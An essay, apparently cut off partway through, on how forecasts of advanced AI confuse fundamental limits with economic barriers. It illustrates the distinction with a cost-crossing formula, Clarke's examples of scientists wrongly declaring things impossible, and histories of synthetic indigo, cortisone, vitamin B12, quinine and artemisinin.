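# Fundamental limits and economic barriers in forecasts of advanced AI

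## How a fundamental limit differs from a cost that is too high

A forecast of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of whether, and by when, computers will do most of the work that people now do with their minds. Governments and investors act on such forecasts, but forecasters disagree by decades. Some of that disagreement is about AI itself. Much of it is about what kind of obstacle is in the way, a question that comes up with any technology that does not exist yet. A goal can be out of reach because nature or logic forbids it, because nobody has found a method, or because the known method costs too much. People call all three cases "impossible", but a law of nature does not change, a missing method may be found within months or only after centuries, and a price usually changes at a rate that people can measure.

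### Three barriers, and a choice

An *in-principle barrier* is a limit set by physics, logic or mathematics that no amount of money or ingenuity can remove. For example, nobody can cool a sealed kitchen by leaving the refrigerator door open. The refrigerator releases the heat it removes from its cabinet back into the room, along with heat from its motor, so the room gets warmer. A better refrigerator would still warm the room, but more slowly.

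A *knowledge barrier* exists when a goal breaks no known law but nobody yet knows how to achieve it. A cure for the common cold is an example. Money can pay for research into a cure, but it can't buy one because none exists yet.

An *economic barrier* exists when a method is known but costs more than anyone is willing to pay. Engineers could build a twenty-kilometer road bridge to an island with a dozen inhabitants, but no government does because a ferry is good enough for so few people.

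Sometimes a technology is not pursued even though none of these barriers is in the way. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is a collection of cases in which someone had a large incentive to go ahead but seemingly did not. Its main list covers those who held back because of harms that would not soon affect them, such as risks to distant people. One example is vaccine challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to see quickly whether a vaccine works. Drug companies and research ethics boards have mostly avoided such trials since 1974, and AI Impacts estimates the loss in the COVID-19 pandemic alone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Another is nuclear power, which Italy turned against in a 1987 referendum and Germany decided in 2011 to shut down. AI Impacts estimates that loss at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000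 to 10,000 lives a year. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, has the largest estimated value on the list, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

Each of those ranges spans a factor of ten, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The cases also mix different kinds of barrier more than the heading suggests. With geoengineering, opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the necessary first experiments, so people's choices are keeping a knowledge barrier in place. With nuclear power, rules that follow from public opposition can raise the price of a plant, and an outsider may then see an economic barrier and miss its political cause.

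### Cost, willingness to pay and the waiting time

Economic barriers lend themselves to arithmetic. Let C be the cost of reaching a goal by the cheapest known *route*, meaning one particular way of getting there. Let V be the *willingness to pay*: the most that some buyer, firm or government would spend to reach it. As long as C is above V, nobody goes ahead. The date at which they meet is the *crossing point*. If C shrinks at a steady yearly rate c while V grows at a steady yearly rate v, the gap between them closes at the two rates combined, and the waiting time in years is

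t = ln(C/V) / (c + v)

Each rate is the natural logarithm (ln) of the yearly factor. A cost that halves every year has c = ln 2, or about 0.69.

For AI, C can be the cost of training or the cost of inference. *Training* is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and a developer pays for it once per model. *Inference* is running the finished model, and somebody pays for it at every use. The size of a training run is usually measured in *FLOPs*, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks how many of these operations AI chips can perform per second for each dollar of their price. As that number rises, training gets cheaper.

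Suppose a task costs $1,000 to do with AI and buyers will pay $1. The gap is 1,000-fold, and its natural logarithm is 6.9. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given AI test score fell 13-fold a year. At that pace, the gap would close in about 2.7 years if V stayed constant. If each dollar instead bought 37% more every year, a pace closer to that of AI chips, it would take about 22 years. If the cost stayed flat, the gap would never close. The table adds two cases in which V also changes.

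| Yearly change | Wait to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|
| Cost falls 13-fold, V constant | 2.7 years |
| Each dollar buys 37% more, V constant | 22 years |
| Cost flat, V doubles | 10 years |
| Each dollar buys 37% more, V doubles | 6.9 years |
| Cost flat, V constant | never |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the gap, so widening the gap from a thousandfold to a millionfold only doubles the wait, whereas going from the fast rate to the slow one multiplies it by eight. A forecaster who gets today's cost wrong by a factor of ten misses the date by eleven months at the fast rate and by more than seven years at the slow one.

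Willingness to pay can be enough to overcome an economic barrier. Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer and early promoter of spaceflight, gives an example in *The Failure of Nerve*, a chapter of his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In 1945 the atomic bomb weighed five tons. Carrying it between continents would take a rocket of about 200 tons, while the German V-2, the most impressive rocket then in existence, weighed 14. American and Soviet planners had the same figures. The Pentagon, which was accountable to taxpayers, nearly abandoned long-range rockets for almost half a decade, until thermonuclear bombs allowed warheads a fifth of the weight. The Soviet Union built the 200-ton rocket. By the time it was ready, the military no longer needed one that large, and the Soviets used it to get into space first.

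### What the formula leaves out

The 22-year figure above assumes steady rates, but actual rates can change abruptly. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. That average covers two very different periods. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Closing the 1,000-fold gap would take 119 years at the earlier rate and ten at the later one.

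AI prices have the opposite pattern. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also depends on the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. A 1,000-fold gap would take a little over two years to close at the first rate and nearly six at the second.

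C is the cost of the cheapest method known today, so a new method can also lower it in a single step that did not appear in any trend line.

A product in everyday use needs many customers who each find the price worth paying, but a first demonstration may need only one rich buyer. A few years after the first airplanes flew, the astronomer William H. Pickering dismissed the idea of crossing the Atlantic in one. Even if a machine could carry one or two passengers over, he wrote, the expense would be prohibitive to all but "the capitalist who could own his own yacht." Pickering meant this as an objection, but he was conceding that some people could afford the crossing.

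The same distinction splits the usual goal of AI forecasting in two. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, whatever it costs to run. *Transformative AGI* does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Two people can therefore agree on everything technical and still give dates for "AGI" many years apart, depending on which kind they mean. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders stress this difference and treat expensive superhuman AGI as a much lower bar than the transformative kind. They make an exception for a single catastrophic act, such as designing a weapon that could end human life, because the machine has to do it only once and "cost is irrelevant." That slightly overstates the point, since somebody must still be able to pay. The V that applies in this case is the budget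 of the richest interested party, which may be millions of times what an employer would pay for an hour of office work.

Finally, people may choose not to act even when C is below V. For challenge trials, C has been far below V for decades, if the estimates are anywhere near right.

### Ruling out one route and ruling out all of them

A claim that a goal is impossible covers every method of achieving it, including methods nobody has thought of, while a finding that one method is too expensive applies only to that method. Clarke collected cases in which eminent scientists overlooked this difference.

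In 1926 A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive then in use, releases less than 1,500. He concluded that shooting at the Moon was "basically impossible." Clarke answered that the fuel does not have to make the trip. A rocket can burn ten or more pounds of fuel near the ground for every pound that escapes. Bickerton's calculation ruled out only a lump of explosive that lifts all of itself to the Moon, a design nobody had proposed. Kerosene with liquid oxygen also holds much more energy per pound than nitroglycerine.

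In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell estimated that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at takeoff for each pound it carried to the Moon and back, which was in effect a cost estimate. Clarke found no fault with the mathematics, but Campbell had assumed a wasteful flight path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel holding itself up against gravity. With the technology of about 1960, the actual figure was roughly one ton per pound. The millionfold difference came from the flight plan, not the price of fuel, and the better plan was already in print when Campbell wrote.

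Simon Newcomb, another astronomer, at least made the kind of claim that a fundamental limit requires. He argued that "no possible combination" of the materials, machines and forces then known could yield a practical flying machine, which would rule out every route built from known parts. The Wright brothers soon proved him wrong with a winged machine powered by a gasoline engine.

Clarke calls these errors failures of nerve, because the facts that refuted them were available at the time. The next chapter, *The Failure of Imagination*, covers cases where the deciding facts were still undiscovered and people mistook a knowledge barrier for an in-principle one. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn what the stars are made of, but the spectroscope later revealed their chemistry from their light. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to uncover the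 structure of the atom, mocked those who hoped to harness its energy. He did not foresee a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start, such as uranium fission. The first chain reaction ran five years after his death. Clarke drew his well-known law from such cases. It holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong. These cases are weak statistical support for the law, because Clarke picked the failures by hand and did not count the scientists who said "impossible" and were right, such as those who rejected perpetual motion machines.

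In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that a technology needs only one way to succeed, and "to fail it must fail in all ways." Most technological goals are better pictured as a set of alternative routes, but critics tend to picture a series of necessary steps and stop once they find a weak one. A plan with ten necessary steps, each 90% likely to work, has a 35% chance of success, while a goal with ten independent routes has a 65% chance that at least one works, even if each is only 10% likely to. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, pursued several ways of obtaining its nuclear fuel at once for this reason.

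Gwern allows that a universal proof of impossibility sometimes exists, as when thermodynamics or information theory rules a goal out. A valid disproof of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, would show that the information in the brain is lost within minutes or hours of death. Multiplying the chances that a person dies in a hospital, that the body is frozen quickly and that the company stays solvent does not disprove cryonics, because each of those steps has a way around it. Even a sound proof applies only where its assumptions hold. An open refrigerator cannot cool a sealed kitchen, but it can cool the kitchen if a hose carries the heat from its coils out of the window.

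One limit of the argument from many routes is that the routes may share a step. Gwern's own example is iterated embryo selection, a proposed way of breeding for chosen traits over many generations of cells in the laboratory. Every version requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, so the whole scheme fails if biologists cannot do that. If ten routes all depend on a step with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one route succeeds is at most 20%, and adding more routes that depend on the same step does not raise that maximum.

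The other limit is money. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program could try several methods side by side because, as Gwern says, money was no object. When the budget is limited, each extra route adds to the cost. Pointing to untried routes is therefore a good answer to someone who says a goal can never be reached, but a much weaker answer to someone who says nobody will pay for it in the next twenty years.

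### Why a proof of possibility is not a date

The opposite error is to treat proof that something can be done as a forecast that it will be. Clarke is careful to avoid this in the introduction, as it stands in the 1999 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, where he says that his concern is "with what, not with when," and that ten years and ten thousand are the same for his purposes. He is less careful at the end of his chapter on nerve, where he writes that anything theoretically possible will be achieved "if it is desired greatly enough." In the terms used above, a large enough V covers any finite C, which is true but leaves open whether anyone's V will ever be that large.

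Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) defends working out in detail how a future technology could function, and gives two successful examples. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI admits to choosing examples that worked, and describes the task as showing a plausible path given enough resources "rather than saying when exactly it'll exist." Tsiolkovsky's equation, for example, did not predict when a rocket would reach space. The delay was longer for Charles Babbage's automatic computing machine. He worked out its principles in the early nineteenth century and had government money to build one, but the precision engineering he needed did not exist, and such machines became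 practical only with the electronics of the 1940s.

Some well-known predictions about AI take the step that Clarke declined to take. Mark Fisher and John Severini trace their history in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of a coming "singularity," a technological transformation of human life. He thought people could be more certain of the event than of the process leading to it, which he called "not important." The philosopher Nick Bostrom said more modestly that present trends have to continue and superintelligence has to be feasible, and that nobody can guarantee either in advance. The inventor Ray Kurzweil dated the singularity to the mid-2040s. He argues that each technology levels off but a faster-improving one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential.

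Gwern uses nearly the same example, of transistors taking over when vacuum tubes could shrink no further, but draws the weaker conclusion that a technology's approaching plateau does not prove that progress will stop. Kurzweil needs the much stronger claim that a successor will always arrive, and on schedule. The historian Henry Adams made a similar argument in the 1900s. Starting from the growth of coal output, he predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

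Clarke's own dates were too late. A novel he wrote in 1947 put the first Moon landing in 1978, nine years after it happened. He later admitted that he and his fellow enthusiasts had also badly underestimated the cost. If they had known in the 1930s that space vehicles would cost billions of dollars, he said, they would have given up, because no one then could have believed that so much money would ever be available. So they had underestimated both C and V, and the second mistake offset the first. He also did not foresee that V might fall again. In 1999 he wrote that he had never imagined people would reach the Moon and then abandon it, and that how long they stayed away would depend on politics and economics as much as on technology.

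## Indigo and cortisone: syntheses that became cheap by a new route

Chemists can often make a natural substance in the laboratory years before anyone can sell it at a profit. Adolf von Baeyer first made the blue dye indigo in 1878, but dyers went on buying it from plantations for another two decades. Lewis Sarett, a chemist at the drug company Merck, made the hormone cortisone in 1944, and five years later a gram still cost $200. Both first syntheses showed that the goal was possible, but an economic barrier remained. Chemists eventually overcame these two barriers, but not those facing the syntheses of vitamin B12, quinine and artemisinin, so the two cases are evidence of how costs come down, not of how often they do.

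### Why long syntheses are expensive

A synthesis is a chain of chemical reactions, and each reaction loses some material to by-products and purification. The share that survives a step is its *yield*. Yields multiply, so if each of n steps keeps a fraction y of the material, yⁿ of it remains at the end. The chemist Carl Djerassi, who worked on cortisone in the early 1950s, said in an interview for the online archive Web of Stories that chemists consider 80% a very good yield and 90% superb, but that two superb steps in a row leave only 81%. The table shows what remains after 36 steps, ignoring differences in weight between the molecules.

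| Yield of each step | Left after 36 steps | Starting material for one gram of product |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.03% | 3,100 grams |
| 90% | 2.3% | 44 grams |
| 95% | 16% | 6 grams |

Every step also needs solvents, labor and equipment. The early steps need the most, because they handle large amounts of material that is lost before the final product.

The same arithmetic makes long routes easy to improve. Raising the yield of each step from 80% to 90% gives 69 times as much product over 36 steps.

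Chemists can also make two halves of the molecule separately and then join them. If each half takes 17 steps, joining them takes one and finishing the molecule takes one more, chemists still have to develop 36 reactions, but no piece of the molecule goes through more than 19 of them. At 80% a step, the final yield is 1.4% instead of 0.03%, or 44 times as much. This route needs two starting materials instead of one, so the saving in material is closer to 22-fold. It works only if the molecule divides into pieces of similar difficulty and a reliable reaction exists for joining them.

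An indigo molecule consists of two identical halves that join when they react with oxygen, so a chemist needs to make only one kind of half. The route is short, and its cost depends mostly on the starting material.

### Seventeen years to a cheap blue dye

In the nineteenth century, indigo came from the leaves of plants grown mainly in British India. Between 1880 and 1896, world output was worth an average of 80 million marks a year, as much as the combined sales of all Europe's coal-tar dye factories, according to *Plantation science* (Kumar, 2007). Anyone who could make indigo more cheaply therefore had a large market to win. Dyers had little reason to pay more for synthetic indigo than for the plant product, so the plantation price limited what makers of synthetic indigo could charge.

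Baeyer began work on indigo in 1865. His 1878 synthesis required isatin, a compound too rare and expensive for industry. In 1880 he found a route from cinnamic acid, and the German chemical company BASF used it to sell an intermediate that textile printers could turn into indigo directly on the cloth. According to Boeck and Koester's *Who Was the First to Synthesize This Molecule?*, few printers bought it, partly because it cost twice as much as natural indigo, and production stopped three years later. A third route, which Baeyer and Viggo Drewsen published in 1882, failed because its starting material was very difficult to make. That material is now easy to buy, and the University of New Brunswick's *The history of indigo* is a handout for a teaching laboratory in which chemistry students make indigo by this route.

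In June 1881 The Spectator reported that artificial indigo cost nearly twice as much as the natural dye. If Baeyer could gradually bring the two prices together, it wrote, "the cultivation must cease." The magazine was right that cultivation would end, but Baeyer's processes never became cheap enough to end it, and the plantations kept their market for another 16 years.

By 1883 chemists knew the structure of indigo, but they still lacked a cheap and abundant starting material. Karl Heumann, a chemist in Zurich, found two possible routes in 1890, and BASF and its rival Hoechst immediately bought the rights. One route began with aniline, which was readily available, but its yields were poor and the companies set it aside. The other began with naphthalene, a plentiful product of coal tar, and its final stages achieved yields of 70 to 90%. The companies needed seven more years of work in laboratories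 and pilot plants to turn the naphthalene route into a factory process.

BASF launched its synthetic indigo in July 1897. The company says the whole effort took 17 years and cost 18 million gold marks. That sum exceeded its share capital at the time but was less than a quarter of what the world spent on indigo in a single year.

BASF had spent a fortune on the better of two known routes, but four years after the launch the other one became better. In 1901 Johannes Pfleger discovered that adding sodium amide to the last step of Heumann's abandoned aniline route greatly improved its yield. According to the New Brunswick handout, Hoechst halted construction of an almost finished indigo factory and refitted it for the new process, at a cost of more than $250 million, presumably in today's money. Versions of the aniline route have been the industry's standard ever since.

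### The planters cut their own costs

Most Western cotton printers switched quickly. John Lightfoot, a colorist at a large English printworks, recorded his first sample cask of BASF's indigo in August 1897 and his last use of the natural dye in March 1900. Exports from Calcutta, the main port for Indian indigo, fell within a decade to less than a fifth of their 1895–96 level. *The Romance of Modern Chemistry*, a popular book of the early twentieth century, put artificial indigo's share of world consumption at 80 to 90%. By 1913 BASF and Hoechst were selling about 9,400 tons a year between them, more than the 8,000 tons that had once required 1.7 million acres of indigo plants.

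The planters tried to compete by making their own dye cheaper. Before 1897 an adviser to the colonial government had urged them to pool their money and pay an eminent scientist to study the whole process, but they felt no pressure from the market and did nothing. Between 1898 and 1904 they opened five laboratories and experimental stations. Their first chemist, Christopher Rawson, developed a way of treating the fermented liquor with ammonia, but it never got beyond the laboratory.

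A better plant looked more promising. By 1903 experimenters had found that indigo from Java yielded 50% more than the native variety. Only 3% of its hard-coated seeds germinated, until a bacteriologist raised the figure to 95% by soaking them in sulfuric acid. If a planter's costs per acre stayed the same, a 50% larger yield would have cut the cost of a pound of dye by a third. In the years before the First World War, natural indigo cost on average 35% more than synthetic, so a cut of about 26% would have closed the gap. But a disease called wilt struck the Java crop in 1909 and got worse every year. The planters asked for their last research station to close in 1913.

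They may also have been wasting half of their dye. In 1907 the chemist William Bloxam reported that the leaves held twice as much of the compound that yields the dye as other chemists believed. He could not show how a factory could recover the extra dye profitably, and his backers stopped funding the work.

Even a healthy Java crop might only have delayed the end. Kumar explains in *Plantation Indigo and Synthetic Indigo* that the makers of synthetic indigo also kept lowering their costs after 1897, so the price the planters had to match kept falling. Wool dyers still preferred natural indigo for technical reasons, and the British government required it for naval uniforms until 1908. These buyers kept a few plantations in business, but by 1906 one firm that had financed scores of indigo factories was offering its last one for sale at as little as a tenth of its value.

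### Forty steps from cattle bile

Synthesizing cortisone took a much longer chain of steps. The adrenal glands produce the hormone in tiny amounts. Edward Kendall, a biochemist at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, spent seven years extracting 40 or 50 grams from 120 tons of cattle glands, according to Time's *Medicine*, a 1952 report on Merck.

Cortisone is a steroid, one of a family of molecules built on the same four rings of carbon atoms. It is difficult to make because it has an oxygen atom on the carbon that chemists number 11, which is very hard to reach. Sarett started from deoxycholic acid, a component of cattle bile that has an oxygen atom on the adjacent carbon, number 12. The first eleven steps of Merck's process only moved that oxygen to carbon 11, according to *Process Chemistry*, a slide presentation on the rival work at Upjohn, a drug company in Michigan. Djerassi counted 40 steps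 in all, a record at the time for a synthesis that starts from a complex natural molecule. *Total synthesis*, making such a molecule from simple starting materials, would have taken even more work.

Sarett's first batch of cortisone, in 1944, was 16 milligrams. Merck eventually made about 100 grams for doctors to experiment with, and in 1948 Philip Hench of the Mayo Clinic found that it had a dramatic effect on a patient's arthritic joints. Sarett and Roche (1995) write in *Max Tishler*, a memoir of the chemist Merck put in charge of production, that the public suddenly wanted thousands of kilograms.

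Tishler's problem was partly low yield. The process turned only a fraction of 1% of the bile acid into cortisone. The overall yield can be this low even when each reaction works well, because forty steps with an average yield under 89% convert less than 1% of the starting material.

There was also too little bile acid to meet the expected demand, and the original process used so much osmium, a rare metal, that full production would have needed more than the United States, and perhaps the world, had. The cost per gram of a small batch is therefore a poor guide to that of a large one, which can be higher if the route depends on something scarce. Even so, Tishler's team had a large-scale process running in what Sarett and Roche call an "astonishingly short time."

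### What the price did

News reports from the period give a fairly consistent series of prices. According to Time, Merck cut its price from $200 to $50 a gram within a year of starting production, and to $16 by 1952. The first cut matches Science News' *Cortisone Cost Cut to One-Fourth Former Price* (1950). In 1951 Time's *Science* gave a wholesale price of $23. NOVA's *Career Milestones* puts the 1949 peak at over $4,000 an ounce, or about $140 a gram, which is lower than $200 but of the same order. The 1960 figure in the table is less certain because it comes from a much later account.

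| Year | Price per gram | Total fall since 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $200 | – |
| 1950 | $50 | 4-fold |
| 1951 | $23 | 9-fold |
| 1952 | $16 | 12.5-fold |
| 1960 | about $1.50 | 130-fold |

These are prices, and production costs may have moved differently. At Senate hearings in 1959, investigators showed that the drug company Schering charged druggists $17.90 for a bottle of a cortisone-like drug that it could buy in bulk and bottle for $1.57. Time's *Drugs* reported that Merck's president, John Connor, testified at the same hearings that his company had cut the price of cortisone from $200 to $20 before it had any competitor, and that it took seven years to recover an investment of $21.8 million. Connor was defending his industry, but the prices printed in 1951 and 1952 support his claim about the early cuts.

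### The first new route and the cheapest one

Meanwhile, many chemists were looking for a way to make cortisone without bile. Djerassi led a team at Syntex, a small company in Mexico City, that made it from the root of a Mexican yam. In August 1951 a single issue of the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* carried four papers on new syntheses, two from Harvard, one from Merck and one from Syntex. Syntex had submitted its paper a few weeks before the others. *Life* magazine photographed the team around a giant root with a vial of sugar presented as cortisone, because the chemists had made only a few milligrams of the real compound.

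In Web of Stories' *The race to synthesise cortisone*, Djerassi called his own victory almost meaningless, because patients do not care who first made a drug and are "interested in getting it the cheapest way." None of the four 1951 syntheses became the main source of cortisone.

In 1952 chemists at Upjohn announced a cheaper method, in which a common mold of the genus *Rhizopus* put an oxygen atom on carbon 11 in one step. They fed the mold progesterone, another steroid hormone, which manufacturers could already make in large quantities from yams. If each chemical step keeps 87% of the material, eleven steps keep 22%, so replacing them with one step that also keeps 87% gives four times as much. The mold could also add the missing oxygen to Compound S, a steroid nearly identical to cortisone that the American chemist Percy Julian had learned to make.

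Soil contains no steroids, although dead plants and animals constantly add them, so chemists were sure that some microbes could break them down. But the chances of finding a microbe that would attack carbon 11 in particular were "very remote," according to Jones in *The Microbiological Hydroxylation of Steroids and Related Compounds*. At least three laboratories looked for one anyway, at almost the same time. Upjohn succeeded with "startling swiftness," according to Hogg in *Steroids, the steroid community, and Upjohn in perspective*.

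Merck had just opened a new production line for the bile process when this happened. In May 1953 it applied for a patent on its own mold method, but it kept the bile process running until 1966. *11 Alpha-Hydroxylation of Steroids by Aspergillus Ochraceus* (Dulaney and McAleer, 1957) describes the mold method. A company will keep using a plant it has already paid for as long as the product sells for more than the next batch costs to make.

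### How much of the fall came from the new route

The price of cortisone fell 12.5-fold between 1949 and 1952, while the cortisone on the market still came from bile, and about another 11-fold by 1960. Improving the old route therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the total fall measured as a ratio, and for 93% of it measured in dollars ($184 of $198.50).

Small gains at each step could account for much of the early fall. Over 40 steps, an average yield of 87% leaves 0.4% of the material, while 91% leaves 2.3%, six times as much. Merck seems to have reached about the higher yield. In 1952 it loaded 1,500 pounds of bile acid at a time, worth $37,500 at quoted prices, and Time's reporter saw 35 pounds of pure cortisone at the end of the plant. If one load produced those 35 pounds, the overall yield was 2.3% by weight.

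By the same figures, the bile acid alone cost $2.36 per gram of cortisone, before labor, solvents or equipment. Merck probably could not have sold cortisone at $1.50 a gram by the old route without much cheaper bile acid or a yield more than 50% higher.

The new route caused only part of the later fall in price, though. Merck kept improving its own process after 1952, and it licensed so many other manufacturers that by 1958 it had only 17% of the market for cortisone and related drugs. Competition can lower a price even when production costs stay the same. The mold therefore probably accounts for less than half of the total fall, measured in ratios.

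Synthetic indigo, by contrast, came down to the plantation price only through a new route, because Baeyer's routes never became that cheap. Improvements to existing routes mattered later, when Pfleger revived the aniline process and the manufacturers kept cutting costs.

### What a forecaster could have known

In 1885 a well-informed forecaster knew that synthetic indigo was possible, that it cost about twice as much as the natural dye, and that the market was enormous. If the forecaster had assumed that the cost would fall 10% a year, it would have met the plantation price in under seven years, around 1892. That guess would have been only five years too early, but nothing in the evidence supported the 10%. BASF had withdrawn its product, so there was no falling cost to measure. A forecaster who assumed flat costs would have concluded that synthetic indigo would never match the plantation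 price. The evidence supported a forecast that somebody would probably find a cheaper starting material, because the reward was so large, but nobody could say when.

Heumann's discovery in 1890 made the date much easier to estimate. The main uncertainty left was how long it would take to build a working factory process, and industrial chemists have experience with that. Few outsiders were following closely enough to benefit. According to the New Brunswick handout, the development went largely unnoticed, and BASF had to hire an independent company to convince skeptics that its indigo was real.

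A forecaster in 1949 had more evidence. Cortisone had a working route with about 40 steps and a yield below 1%, so a chemist could calculate that modest improvements would multiply the output several times. Merck also had a record of turning difficult laboratory syntheses into cheap products, such as riboflavin (vitamin B2), which became affordable enough to add to white bread. A prediction of $20 a gram within a few years would have been reasonable and correct. Predicting the later fall was harder. The price dropped by an average of 57% a year from 1949 to 1952. At that rate it would have reached $1.50 in 1955, but it took until 1960.

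No one could have predicted when the mold would be found, but so many laboratories were trying different routes that some breakthrough was likely. Demand for cortisone had been the bigger surprise, a year earlier. Until Hench treated his patient in 1948, Merck was hoping to use cortisone for Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands with about 800 new cases a year. A forecaster in 1947 could have judged the chemistry perfectly and still concluded that nobody would build a factory to make it.

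## Vitamin B12, quinine and artemisinin: syntheses that worked and never paid

Cheaper production methods made synthetic indigo, and later cortisone, affordable for ordinary buyers. Chemists have also made vitamin B12, quinine and the malaria drug artemisinin without the organisms that produce them in nature, but those syntheses never took over the market, and synthetic gold has had even less commercial success.

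### A vitamin that took chemists twelve years

Vitamin B12 is the most complex vitamin, a large ring of smaller rings with a cobalt atom at its center. Robert Burns Woodward at Harvard and Albert Eschenmoser at ETH Zurich began working separately on its synthesis around 1960, joined forces in 1965 and finished in 1972. According to the Science History Institute's *Robert Burns Woodward*, the project involved about 100 people from 20 nations, most of them postdoctoral researchers. Their working time added up to almost 177 years.

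Each group made one half of the molecule. In the summer of 1970 they had a compound close to the goal, after what Woodward, in *The Total Synthesis of Vitamin B12*, called "some ninety-five steps." At a yield of 90% a step, 95 steps in a row would have left about one part in 22,000, so making the halves separately saved a great deal of material. Half of the crystals at the end were the wrong compound, with one side chain above the plane of the molecule instead of below it. The groups stopped at their target, cobyric acid, one stage short of the vitamin. Other chemists had learned to turn cobyric acid into B12 in 1960.

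Bacteria make vitamin B12 with their own enzymes, so nobody needed the chemical synthesis to supply it. Industry relies entirely on fermentation because chemical synthesis takes about 70 steps and costs too much, according to *Propionibacterium spp*, a review of one useful group of these bacteria, though counts of the steps vary. *A synthetic cell-free 36-enzyme reaction system for vitamin B12 production* reports that established fermentation methods yield more than 200 milligrams per liter in a little over eight days. An adult needs about 2.4 micrograms a day, so one liter holds a day's supply for more than 80,000 people.

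Other biological routes also have trouble competing with these bacteria. The same paper puts the yield from engineered *E. coli*, which is much easier to modify, at less than 1 milligram per liter.

The B12 synthesis is a weak example of commercial failure, because Woodward and Eschenmoser wanted chemical knowledge and got it. Early in the project, a reaction that gave an unexpected result helped lead Woodward to the rules he worked out with Roald Hoffmann, which predict how a large class of reactions will go. Universities and research funders were willing to pay for the first few milligrams, but no vitamin company was willing to pay for a kilogram made the same way.

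### Quinine and the drugs that replaced it

Synthetic quinine did have willing buyers. In 1850, quinine from the bark of the cinchona tree was the only effective treatment for malaria, and the French Society of Pharmacy offered 4,000 francs to anyone who could deliver half a pound of synthetic quinine by the following January. Nobody claimed the prize. The need became desperate again in the Second World War, when Germany captured the European reserves in Amsterdam in 1940 and Japan took the Dutch plantations on Java in 1942 (Kaufman and Rúveda, *The Quest for Quinine*, 2005).

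In the spring of 1944, Woodward, then in his twenties, and William Doering announced a synthesis of quinine. The New York Times ran the headline "Synthetic Quinine Produced, Ending Century Search," and *Life* magazine also covered them. They had made 30 milligrams of quinotoxine, a close relative of quinine, and relied for the last stage on a very brief 1918 report that they had not checked. According to Chemistry World's *US chemists have reproduced a 90-year old experiment*, American chemists eventually repeated the 1918 experiment and found that it worked, but the hope of scaling up Woodward and Doering's synthesis was never realized.

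Science News Letter reported at the time that the synthesis had turned five pounds of chemicals into the equivalent of 40 milligrams of quinine, a ratio of about 57,000 to one. Kaufman and Rúveda estimate that producing synthetic quinine commercially, if it was feasible at all, would have cost about 200 times as much as natural quinine. If chemists had halved the cost every year, they would have matched the price of natural quinine in late 1951.

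By then few doctors would have wanted it. Bayer had been selling a synthetic antimalarial, Atabrine, since 1932. The United States expanded production of it after losing its quinine supply, and the military always had enough, according to *Pitfalls in a Discovery*, the malaria researcher G. Robert Coatney's 1961 address to the American Society of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene. But Atabrine stained the skin and eyes and upset the stomach, so a wartime program screened some 16,000 compounds for something better and tested about 80 of them on human malaria. The best was chloroquine, which worked in a single weekly dose and was moderately cheap to make. American researchers first tried it in people in early 1944, within months of the quinine headlines. In fiscal year 1962, a single US aid agency bought 137 million chloroquine tablets.

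A Bayer chemist first made chloroquine in 1934, but the company dropped it, apparently because it seemed slightly more toxic than Atabrine. Bayer's American partner, Winthrop, held a patent covering it from 1941 but made none until government scientists asked. Coatney suspected that the Germans had also thought the process too costly to be profitable, and that Winthrop accepted their judgment. If so, a wrong cost estimate helped delay the best malaria drug of its time by nearly a decade.

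People still buy quinine, but bark can meet the demand. Kaufman and Rúveda put the output of quinine and related compounds at 300 to 500 tons a year, all from bark, and about 60% of the quinine goes into tonic water and other soft drinks. Chloroquine and Atabrine ended the emergency, and with it the need of the only buyer who might have paid 200 times the normal price.

### Artemisinin and a price that moved

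Artemisinin is the basis of today's leading malaria treatments. Until 2013 it came only from sweet wormwood, which farmers grow mostly in China and Vietnam. Chemistry World's *French pharma firm set to supply a third of the world's artemisinin* reports a production cycle of at least 14 months, so supply lags behind demand. When a shortage raises the price, farmers plant more wormwood, and their harvest then floods the market.

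In 2004 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation began funding an alternative, on which it eventually spent $64 million. Jay Keasling's team at the University of California, Berkeley, engineered a yeast that makes artemisinic acid, one chemical stage away from the drug. The French company Sanofi converted the acid into artemisinin chemically, so the product is called semi-synthetic. Sanofi opened a factory in Garessio, Italy, in April 2013, and by 2014 it could make 50 to 60 tonnes a year, a third of what the world needed.

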